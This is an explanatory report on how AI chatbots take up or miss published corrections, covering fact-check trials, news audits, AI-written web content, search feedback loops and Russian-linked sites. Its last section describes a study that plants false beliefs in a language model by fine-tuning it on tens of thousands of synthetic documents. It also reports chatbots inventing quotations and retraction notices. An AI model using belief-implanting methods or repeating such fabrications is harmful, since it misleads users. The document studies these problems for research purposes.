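Full Fact ran the most direct test. From February 2026, the charity's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing the fact-check and again afterwards. In the first five months they logged 39 major errors, 33 before a fact-check came out and six after. These figures count mistaken claims, and several models often made the same mistake.

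Some chatbots clearly corrected their earlier errors. Grok had accepted an AI-generated image of burning ambulances as a genuine picture of a real arson attack on a Jewish charity in London. A Gemini model had wrongly said that the commentator Katie Hopkins confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both later gave the right answer and referred to Full Fact's articles. Every model that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for an election victory celebration also corrected itself.

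Other errors persisted. Grok still labeled as real both an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Gemini 3.1 Pro still described real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. After a fact-check of a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, Grok stopped calling the image real, but two Gemini models still did.

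In one case a new error replaced the old one. Full Fact asked whether the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the country. Grok correctly answered that he hadn't, but falsely added that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After the fact-check, Grok dropped the invented remark but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. He had taken office only that January, so Grok may have combined a new web page with older training data. Chatbots had a similar problem in the European broadcasters' 2025 audit, where they were slow to update facts about leaders, including the pope, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong 45% of the time*.

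The trial doesn't provide a success rate. Full Fact describes seven claims on which at least one model corrected its answer and five on which at least one repeated its error, with the Artemis image in both groups. It gives no second result for the other 22. It also doesn't show how long corrections took, because it reports only that some answers had changed "days later". A model that was right the second time could have changed its answer an hour after publication or just before the reporter asked again.

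We can't be sure that the fact-check caused every change, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question and other news outlets may have debunked the claim in the meantime. The best evidence that it had an effect comes from the cases where a model cited Full Fact's article. To separate the effect of a correction from ordinary variation, researchers could ask each question several times before and after publication, and do the same for claims with no fact-check.

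Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, which isn't how most people use Gemini. Google said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. The objection is reasonable if the trial is used to measure how often ordinary users see errors. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made two of the errors that persisted, belonged to what Full Fact described as Google's most recent generation. Google also ran its retest after the fact-checks were online, so the retest can't show what the website would have answered before then.

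OpenAI also pointed out that Full Fact had used developer access and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. The links could matter a great deal, because a model that can't open one has to guess what the picture shows. It also has less to search with, so it may miss a fact-check that describes the picture in detail.

### Finding the right page

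Chatbots can use very recent pages. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details in BBC News stories published that day. Four answered more than 90 percent correctly. With web search turned off, accuracy fell from 89–97 percent to 51–61 percent. Guessing among the five options would give 20 percent.

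The chatbots scored that well partly because they were given answer options. When the researchers repeated one day's test without the options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average. The BBC is also prominent in search results, and an editor's note on a small news site would be harder to find. With a correction, the false version is online too, which mostly wasn't the case for these news stories. Still, the test shows that something published in the morning can affect a chatbot's answers the same day.

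Most of the errors came from the search. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), which summarises the study, the chatbot found nothing sufficiently relevant in 38.8 percent of the 1,497 wrong answers. In another 32.7 percent, it used a page on the same subject that gave different facts. Language models sorted the errors into these groups, so the exact shares are uncertain. When a chatbot found a correct source, it nearly always took the right answer from it. The use of pages with different facts is worrying for corrections, because an uncorrected copy of an article matches a question about as well as the corrected one.

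Some chatbots rarely link to particular publishers. Grok linked to the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent, and Claude in none. The BBC restricts automated copying of its pages and has threatened legal action against AI companies that ignore the restrictions, so the companies that comply will cite it less. A correction on a site with similar restrictions might reach those companies' chatbots only if another site reports it.

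The chatbots were also less accurate in Hindi, averaging 79 percent on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and about 89 to 91 percent on those from the other five services. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot answered 10 percent, a figure from an English-language industry site, although the BBC Hindi article gave 7 percent. A chatbot could similarly use an English page instead of a correction published only in Hindi.

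For *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) asked the French company Mistral's chatbot whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president. It replied in English that there was no credible evidence of such a petition, but in Mandarin it answered yes and cited China's state news agency. Chatbots can sometimes carry a correction across languages, though. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told Huo at NPR that chatbots had found him debunkings that existed only in Turkish.

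The wording of the question also matters, and people who believe a falsehood are likely to build it into what they ask. Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in some of their questions about American and Canadian news. The four leading models they tested answered 88 to 96 percent of the accurate questions correctly, but only 19 to 70 percent of the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the false detail 80 percent of the time but chose the right answer only 55 percent of the time. Grok flagged it less often, 59 percent of the time, but had the highest accuracy because its searches often turned up the true facts.

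*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims rated by the American fact-checker PolitiFact. The models had to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings each claim had received. The researchers scored them with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each rating equally, however common it is. Without outside information, the models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's rarely found relevant pages.

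The researchers then gave the models summaries of the most relevant PolitiFact articles, and the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. Some improvement was almost certain, because a summary of a fact-check largely gives away the rating. A chatbot that has opened the right correction has the same advantage, so the result suggests that it will usually follow what it reads. Search has probably improved since these models came out. The claims also covered 18 years, so the test is of little use for judging how chatbots perform in the first hours after a correction.

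### What models learn from corrections

Some evidence suggests that models also learn corrections in training. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* (2026) tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight state-sponsored influence operations and collected 2,268 responses. The models rejected the fabrication in 81 percent of responses and repeated it in 3 percent. The other 16 percent would have left a reader unable to tell whether the claim was true.

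The models rejected fabrications 93 percent of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked them, compared with 76 percent for fabrications without a fact-check. According to the preprint, a single published fact-check can move a model from hedging to outright rejection. Models also repeated the particular vocabulary of fact-checks published early enough to be in their training data, which suggests that the models had learned from those fact-checks.

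The 17-point gap may overstate the effect of fact-checks, because fact-checkers choose what to cover. They may prefer claims that are prominent or easy to disprove, and a prominent claim also attracts news reports and official denials that a model can learn from. The repeated vocabulary is harder to explain this way, but the preprint treats that analysis as exploratory. A stronger test would compare versions of the same model trained with and without the fact-checks.

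Models seem much worse at recognizing that a scientific paper has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, without web access. Thelwall gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The models answered no for 82, 84 and 88 percent.

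These retractions should have been easy to identify because the papers had attracted unusual attention on social media and journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. All three models correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted. Independent guessing at their individual rates would have produced an average of about 0.5 such papers, so the models had learned something about a few of them. But even when a model had learned of a retraction, it usually got the reasons or the details of the notice wrong.

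The wording of the question may have made the models seem less able to recognize retractions than they were. It told them to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied that the text they had been given didn't mention a retraction, so some may have been following instructions. But most people who ask a chatbot about a medical treatment don't ask whether the studies behind it have been retracted, so in ordinary use there is even less to prompt a model to mention a retraction.

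The way journals publish retractions probably contributes. The notice is often on a separate page, while the original abstract remains in databases, saved copies and summaries in other papers. Training data may therefore contain many passages that connect a paper's title with its findings and very few that connect it with the retraction. Thelwall suggests that models may fail to retain the retraction, or may store it in a way that a prompt with the title and abstract doesn't retrieve.

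A web search can miss the notice for a similar reason. Nature's notice for one paper in the test, on superconductivity, describes problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. Someone asking about superconductors that work near room temperature would use words much closer to those in the paper's abstract. Unless the chatbot checks the paper's status separately, it could find the paper but not the notice.

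A warning in the title works much better. Thelwall's comparison set of about 34,000 papers, all assumed to be sound, included three retracted ones with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When the models received the full text, they recognised the retraction in eight of nine attempts. Three papers are too few for a precise rate, but databases could easily copy the marked title along with the abstract. The models falsely described a sound paper as retracted in only about one in 900 usable answers, although they sometimes invented an entire retraction notice to go with it.

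### Do chatbots repeat fewer falsehoods than they used to?

NewsGuard has repeatedly tested leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same year, the chatbots gained web search, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero.

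That change in refusals makes the comparison less alarming than it sounds. Among the questions chatbots did answer, the false share rose from about 26 percent (18 out of 69) to 35 percent. If the remaining answers all rejected the claim, the share of prompts correctly rebutted also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Web search therefore seems to have helped chatbots spread corrections as well as falsehoods. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that Claude's rate of false answers didn't change over the year, while Gemini's rose from 7 to 17 percent.

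By January 2026 the rate had fallen to just over 28 percent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Lin and Blachez's test for NewsGuard, published in July, found rates of 24 percent in English and 33 percent in Mandarin. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the test covered only claims favourable to China and the published rates exclude prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The August 2025 test included such prompts, which ordinary users rarely write.

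All these tests are small. The January test used ten false claims, so one unusually convincing claim could shift the result by several points. Lin and Blachez asked each chatbot 20 ordinary questions per language. Meta AI's rates of 10 percent in English and 25 percent in Mandarin therefore come from two and five false answers. Lin and Blachez also tested Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were much older than the versions Suzgun and colleagues had already used in February.

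In a test with NewsGuard, which Huo reported in August 2026, NPR asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. To meet NPR's fairly strict standard for a debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. When asked about the false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The caveat that it couldn't find official confirmation didn't appear until the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped early would have been misinformed. NPR didn't count such answers as debunkings.

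One of NPR's examples gives a rough upper limit on the delay. In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukrainian forces. When researchers asked in mid-July why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots and Google's search summary rejected the premise. The correct account had reached all of them within about six weeks, and perhaps much sooner, but this was a major event with plenty of reliable coverage.

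Broader audits find higher error rates because they count more kinds of mistake. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that the European broadcasters' audit found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers, most often with sources. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI tested four chatbots on elections and found a factual error in nearly 36 percent of their answers. Neither figure measures how chatbots respond to corrections, since many of the errors concerned facts that had never needed correcting.

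The subject of a claim seems to matter as much as the choice of chatbot. Lin and Blachez found that chatbots gave false answers to 35 percent of questions about claims aimed at Taiwan and 20 percent of those about claims aimed at the West. They think this is because international media report little of Taiwan's local news, so much of what chatbots find comes from Chinese state outlets. Huo describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that similarly found AI tools gave more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

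## How do AI errors return to AI systems through web search?

When someone posts a chatbot's false answer online, a search engine can index the page, and another chatbot can find it and cite it as a source. This feedback loop needs only a web search, whereas the one that runs through training data takes months.

### Bard, Bing and a joke

In the best-documented case, an error spread from one chatbot to another in about a day. Someone on the technology forum Hacker News had joked that Google would close its new chatbot, Bard, within a year. By 21 March 2023, a user had asked Bard when it would shut down, and Bard replied that it already had, using the joke as its source. The user posted the exchange on Twitter, and Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023) reported it. By 7:25 the next morning, New York time, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was also telling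 people that Bard had shut down.

Bing cited the Windows Central article as evidence for the false claim, although the headline called Bard's answer a mistake. Windows Central's follow-up, *Google Bard and Bing Chat*, says the article's writer was surprised because they had thought the piece was clear. A report from The Verge in the AI Incident Database adds that someone had used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the shutdown. Bing began giving the correct answer before the reporter finished writing, but it isn't clear whether Microsoft fixed it by hand or Bing found better pages.

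Better sources wouldn't prevent mistakes like Bing's. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split Google's search summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11 percent of them, though some of these claims may still have been true. The credibility of the pages had little to do with how faithfully the summaries reflected them.

Errors can enter the loop without AI. In 2025 several websites reported as fact a rumour that the US government would make drivers over 80 take a road test every year. ChatGPT then included it in a list of news for older adults, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Is AI making it easier to spread false information as news?*

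### From Wikipedia to Grokipedia

A similar loop existed on Wikipedia long before chatbots. Someone adds an unsourced claim, a journalist copies it, and an editor then cites the journalist's article as proof. In 2008, for example, an American student wrote in the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers repeated the invented name, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as its source.

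The Wikipedia loop usually takes longer because a person has to copy the claim at each step. It is also easier to trace because Wikipedia records the date of every edit, so anyone can check whether a claim was in the article before its supposed source came out.

Grokipedia, the online encyclopaedia that xAI's Grok writes, could speed up this loop. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that it went live on 27 October 2025 and that many of its articles came almost entirely from Wikipedia. By mid-January, according to EDMO's *Elon Musk's latest move*, it had more than six million articles, some of which cited unreliable sources. DigiBanglaTech's *ChatGPT Now References XAI's Grokipedia in Responses* describes tests by The Guardian in which ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects, but not on well-covered ones such as the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. ChatGPT cited it for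 claims about the historian Richard Evans that the newspaper had already refuted.

Errors in Grokipedia have also become harder to correct. Techdirt's Masnick and Moody quote an investigation by the legal site Lawfare, which found that Grokipedia had largely stopped processing suggested edits in April 2026. Users' requests to add SpaceX's 12 June stock market listing were still waiting for review. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits Grokipedia with finding obscure facts but considers it full of errors.

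Chatbots cite Grokipedia far less than Wikipedia. The marketing software company Ahrefs counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, a ratio of about one to 70, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). But these totals could hide heavier use of Grokipedia on obscure subjects, where other sources are least likely to contradict an error.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

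The amount of AI text online gives some idea of how often a search tool could find it, although AI-written text isn't necessarily false. Most of the recent estimates use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers also use to train language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) examined a snapshot of 10,000 English pages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, sorted 55,400 English articles by publication date. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) instead counted whole sites on which AI had written most of the text.

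| Study | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | About 24% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over one-third |
| Graphite | Newly published English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

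The share is higher among new pages because much of the web predates ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' figure is more than twice Pew's, even though both used a detector called Open Pangram on pages from the same archive. Visokay and colleagues adjusted for the AI text that detectors miss and left out very short pages, which probably explains much of the difference.

The studies also seem to disagree about growth. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near 50 percent since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. If half of new pages are AI-written, the overall share will keep rising towards 50 percent, but its growth should normally slow as it gets closer. The acceleration may therefore come from pages that Graphite didn't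 count, such as product descriptions, or from people publishing and rewriting pages faster.

AI text is most common on sites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5 percent of pages in the least-linked group and 11.6 percent in the most-linked group. Search engines have traditionally favoured well-linked sites, which should keep many AI pages out of the top results on popular subjects. On obscure subjects, search engines may have few other pages to show.

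### How much AI text do search tools return?

Researchers He and Govindan entered 10,000 how-to questions into Bing in 2025. Sites written mostly by AI made up 13.6 percent of the sites they could classify, and about two-thirds of the questions had at least one such site in the top 20 results. An earlier version of the study, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), found no significant sign that Bing ranked these sites lower.

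Chatbots cite AI-written pages too. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then checked the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect. About 16 percent appeared to be AI-written. The share was 27.8 percent for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT.

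Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found a much higher share for ChatGPT, 38.9 percent in January 2026 and 42.7 percent in June. Most of their questions asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and companies have a strong incentive to publish pages that answer them. For other questions the June figure was 27.5 percent. They also used a different detector and counted pages of mixed authorship as AI-written.

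Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which wrote in an article on AI writing that AI articles "largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT". That claim relies on an older study. Particle's *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online* reports that in the older study, people had written 86 percent of top Google results and 82 percent of the pages chatbots cited. The newer figures make Graphite's claim doubtful, at least for ChatGPT and commercial questions.

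### What AI-text detectors miss

All these estimates depend on programs that look for statistical patterns typical of language models. Even a small rate of false alarms matters when people wrote most of the text. He and Govindan give the example of a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written sites on a web where 5 percent of sites are AI-written. Even if it catches every AI-written site, about one in six of the sites it flags will be human-written. Their own method reduces false alarms by combining 15 pages from each site, and it wrongly flagged only 0.12 percent of human-written sites in tests. One of these was a site that hosts the Bible, probably because detectors tend to mistake text they memorised in training for AI output.

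Detectors also miss AI text, especially when it is short, comes from a new model or isn't in English. Graphite reports that its three detectors missed less than 2 percent on average, but it tested them on articles it had generated itself. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested two detectors on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, and each detector missed about 30 percent. Some of those articles may have had human authors, so the true miss rate could be lower. If the detector they used on pages cited by chatbots missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages, the AI share would be about 23 percent instead of 16.

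The line between AI and human writing is also unclear because people use AI to outline, draft and edit, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out. AI detectors don't check whether a page is true, and a chatbot's error will pass as human writing if a person restates it in their own words.

### Two simulations of a web full of AI text

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) studied what happens as AI-written pages compete with existing ones. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and used Google to collect ten web pages for each. They then added one AI-written page per question in each of 20 rounds, until two-thirds of the pages were AI-written. A search program chose the ten best pages, and a language model answered from them. They compared BM25, a standard word-matching method, with a language model that ranked the pages.

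In one version of the experiment, a small GPT-5 model combined several of the original pages into an article designed to rank well. In the other, it wrote an eye-catching article and then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones.

| AI pages added | Ranking method | AI share of top ten, when half the pool was AI | AI share of top ten, when two-thirds was AI | Answer accuracy, start to end |
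|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to rank well | Word matching | 68% | 81% | 68.2% to 67.7% |
| Designed to rank well | Language model | 76% | 80% | 68.4% to 70.2% |
| Deliberately false | Word matching | 24% | 19% | 68.2% to 65.6% |
| Deliberately false | Language model | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 68.4% to 67.9% |

AI pages designed to rank well took more than their share of the top places in search results, yet the answers stayed about as accurate. That isn't surprising, because an AI judge rated 67 percent of these pages correct, compared with 52 percent of the originals. Yu and colleagues conclude that the variety of sources collapsed, but they infer this from the share of AI pages and didn't measure how much the pages differed.

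The deliberately false pages test the spread of falsehoods more directly, and they did much worse. Even when word matching put them in the top ten, they made up at most 0.5 percent of the answering model's citations. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points, some of which could be due to chance. But these pages were at a disadvantage because the model wrote them without seeing the originals, whereas it wrote the other AI pages using keywords from the originals. The experiment therefore can't show whether the ranking model detected false claims or just ranked pages higher when they fitted the question better. A single invented quotation in an otherwise accurate article would probably be harder to filter out.

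Druck and Smith measured only how similar a model's answers to the same question were. They gave the model pages that ChatGPT or Google's summaries had cited for 1,019 questions and had it answer each question ten times. They then turned some of the answers into articles, added these to the sources and asked again. In their most realistic version, the new articles competed with the original pages in a search. They counted a question as "collapsed" when all ten answers named the same items. For questions that didn't involve comparing named things, they counted it as collapsed when the answers they checked were all paraphrases of each other.

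By the end, 79.6 percent of the 1,528 simulations had collapsed. When the question was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", xQc went from appearing in half of the answers to appearing in all of them, while Ninja, at first a frequent choice, disappeared. The model itself did not change, unlike in model collapse, which comes from training on AI output.

In a version that replaced one source per round with an article based on the model's own answer, 22.8 percent of comparison questions had collapsed after a single replacement, up from about 3 percent. The model cited articles based on its own answers 38.9 percent of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4 percent and human-written pages 7.4 percent. It still cited articles based on its own answers much more often when comparing sources it had rated equally direct, relevant and well organised.

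This preference could also help errors persist. If a model's own false answer were published as an article, the model might select that article over a page with the correct answer. Druck and Smith didn't test this, and they left out questions with a single correct answer. Their simulation also didn't add new human writing, which would probably slow the collapse if it were included. Graphite advises companies on appearing in AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

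### The dispute over Russian-linked sites

The Pravda network is a group of websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers to relevant questions. It suggested that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods for AI systems to find or train on.

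In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less repetition. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

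All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions, and none came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, subjects with so little reliable text that poor sources dominate the results. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using some designed to get around safeguards, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

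The two percentages aren't directly comparable because they depend heavily on how obscure the questions are. The audit's 416 answers came from only 13 questions, five of them from NewsGuard, so different questions could have changed its figure considerably. Still, the pattern is good evidence that flooding the web doesn't easily displace reliable sources on well-covered subjects.

The evidence against grooming is weaker for obscure subjects. A propaganda site can fill a data void, whether or not its owners planned to. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, because the Pravda sites republish everything instead of concentrating on neglected subjects.

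A larger study suggests that such sites are a small but regular part of what chatbots cite. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI assistants on 100 claims. On the war in Ukraine, 1.5 to 4.6 percent of the rated sources had low credibility, depending on the assistant. About three-quarters of the roughly 130 disinformation sources cited on that subject had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Across all subjects, the two ChatGPT models cited at least one disinformation source in about one in seven conversations. When GPT-5 used its slower "thinking" mode, its share of low-credibility sources fell from 2.2 to 0.4 percent.

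Many AI errors create a data void. If a chatbot invents a book or an event, no reliable page about it exists until someone publishes a correction. Before that, a search for the book or event may return nothing but copies of the error, even if no one is trying to manipulate the results.

### When would an error keep growing?

Whether an error spreads or dies out depends on how fast new copies appear and how fast people remove the old ones. The following model is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose each standing copy leads to *b* new copies a month, and people remove or correct copies at a monthly rate *c*. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the expected number after *t* months is:

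*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^((*b* − *c*)*t*)

The number of copies of an error grows if *b*, the monthly rate at which each copy produces new ones, is greater than *c*, the monthly rate at which people remove copies, and shrinks if *b* is smaller. If people remove half of all copies within 10 months, *c* is ln 2 / 10, or about 0.069. The number of copies then stays constant if each copy produces one new copy about every 14 months.

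For papers that journals do retract, the median time from the first PubPeer comment to retraction is also ten months. Wikipedia citations of retracted papers went unrepaired for a median of 1,344 days. At that pace, *c* falls to about 0.016, and one new copy per existing copy about every five years would replace those removed. If editors removed half of all copies within a week, each copy would have to produce about three new ones a month.

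A single error can still die out by chance when *b* is greater than *c*. In the standard random version of this model, the probability that all descendants of one copy eventually disappear is *c*/*b*. With *b* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.069, 69 percent of errors would eventually disappear, while the rest would keep multiplying.

For copies that pass through AI search, *b* is the product of three quantities: the number of AI answers that use a page each month, the share of those answers that repeat the error, and the share of the repeated errors that someone publishes where a search engine can find them. In an invented example, if 50 answers a month use the page, half of them repeat the error, and people publish one in 200 of the repeated errors, *b* is 0.125, well above 0.069. The model assumes constant rates, although a correction that ranks well could lower *b* for every copy at once.

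Estimating *b* would require a sample of errors chosen before anyone knew which ones would spread. Researchers would have to search every month for copies, including reworded ones, and record when each appeared and disappeared. Invented references would be a good place to start because their titles are distinctive, and some already have entries in Google Scholar. Researchers would also need to know where each copy came from, since two pages with the same error may share a source or may come from two models that made the same mistake independently.

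The most useful missing data are AI companies' logs of which pages their systems retrieved and what they answered. Even totals for a list of known false pages would help estimate the first two quantities. Researchers could find out how much AI search adds by comparing these errors with equally obscure ones that people made before chatbots could search the web.

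## What happens when a falsehood and its correction both enter training data?

A language model can learn a false claim even from documents that plainly warn that it is false, and developers have no dependable way to remove the claim afterwards. However, the experiments behind this finding repeated each claim about 100 to 40,000 times in the training text, and few AI errors have that many copies on the web. Many corrections are also missing from the training data because they are published after the training cutoff.

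### How web text becomes training data

Developers start with web pages that a program called a crawler has copied. They filter out spam and poor writing, remove duplicates, and train a model on what is left. People publish some of the model's answers, and the next crawl picks them up. Some AI text enters training data without first appearing on the web. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came out in September 2026, on a mix that included synthetic data from other models.

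Removing duplicates can determine whether the falsehood, its correction, or both stay in the training data. Suppose a crawler copies a news article with an invented quotation in March, and copies it again in June after the editor has replaced the quotation. A program that removes near-duplicates may keep only one version, possibly the old one, while a program that removes only exact copies will keep both. *Dated Data* (2024) found several versions of the same Wikipedia articles in collections that developers thought they had deduplicated. Many of these versions were old, so a model's knowledge could be out of date even for the period before its official cutoff.

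Developers also have reasons to keep some duplicates. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on building an open model, cites an earlier finding that removing every duplicate from a whole collection can make training less efficient, perhaps because it discards good documents. Copies can be a sign of quality, since people repost well-regarded articles on many sites. But people also repost popular false stories, and they rarely repost the corrections as often.

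### Corrections that miss the cutoff

The New York Times published the invented Poilievre quotation on 14 April 2026 and corrected it on 1 May. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's cutoff as 30 April, so the training data could include the false version but not the correction, which came one day later. The false version may also be missing, since a crawler had only 16 days to collect the article before the cutoff. According to LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*, the model came out on 3 September, so without web search it could have repeated the error four months after the correction.

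The table compares the dates of four errors from earlier sections with the cutoffs of recent models. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and, for the newest model listed, *Claude Fable 5.1*.

| Error | Published | Corrected | Models with a cutoff in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report for the Australian government | 14 August 2025 | 3 October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (August 2025) |
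| PNAS commentary with invented references | 29 September 2025 | 6 July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 (January 2026), GPT-6 Astra (April 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 (June 2026) |
| KPMG's report on AI and customer service | October 2025 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra |
| New York Times quotation | 14 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra |

The dates show only that these models could have trained on the error without its correction. Anthropic gives only the month of each cutoff, so the training data for the two models with an August 2025 cutoff may end just before the Deloitte report.

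Several models often share a cutoff, so one late correction can be missing from the training data of all of them. The Australian government posted another corrected version of the Deloitte report on 3 February 2026, just after the January cutoff of three Claude models. Fable 5.1, with training data up to June, came out on 1 September, almost seven months after that correction. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, the older Fable 5 will stay available until at least 9 June 2027, 16 months after the correction.

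The faster a correction comes, the less likely it is that at least one training cutoff falls between the error and the correction. If a developer's cutoffs are *G* days apart and a correction takes *L* days, that chance is *L*/*G*, up to a maximum of 1. The cutoffs for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are about 150 days apart. At that spacing, a 17-day lag like the Times's has an 11 percent chance of spanning a cutoff, and a one-day lag has less than a 1 percent chance. The PNAS commentary's 280-day lag would always span at least one.

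### Training on documents with warnings

When a correction is published before a model's training cutoff, the training data can contain both the false text and a warning about it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme version of this. For each of 24 false claims, the researchers had an AI system write 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the mix, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of text.

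The claims ranged from plausible ones about recent events to "egregious" ones, such as a false law of gravity. The models adopted most of them, but adopted the egregious ones less strongly. They used the false claims in related tasks and defended them when a second model argued against them. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case a model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes, then settled on the false figure of 450°F.

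Slocum and colleagues then added a warning to the top of every document. One version described the document as synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. Both warnings weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones.

When Slocum and colleagues asked the models whether documents with such warnings were trustworthy, the models easily identified the documents as false. But training does not require the models to make that judgement. It makes each next word in a document more probable, and in these documents one warning preceded hundreds of words that supported the claim.

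Slocum and colleagues found that a different kind of label did work. They trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction in which they told it that the claims were false and that it should pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. A model can apparently learn to use a false claim only when given a particular instruction, but web pages rarely contain such instructions.

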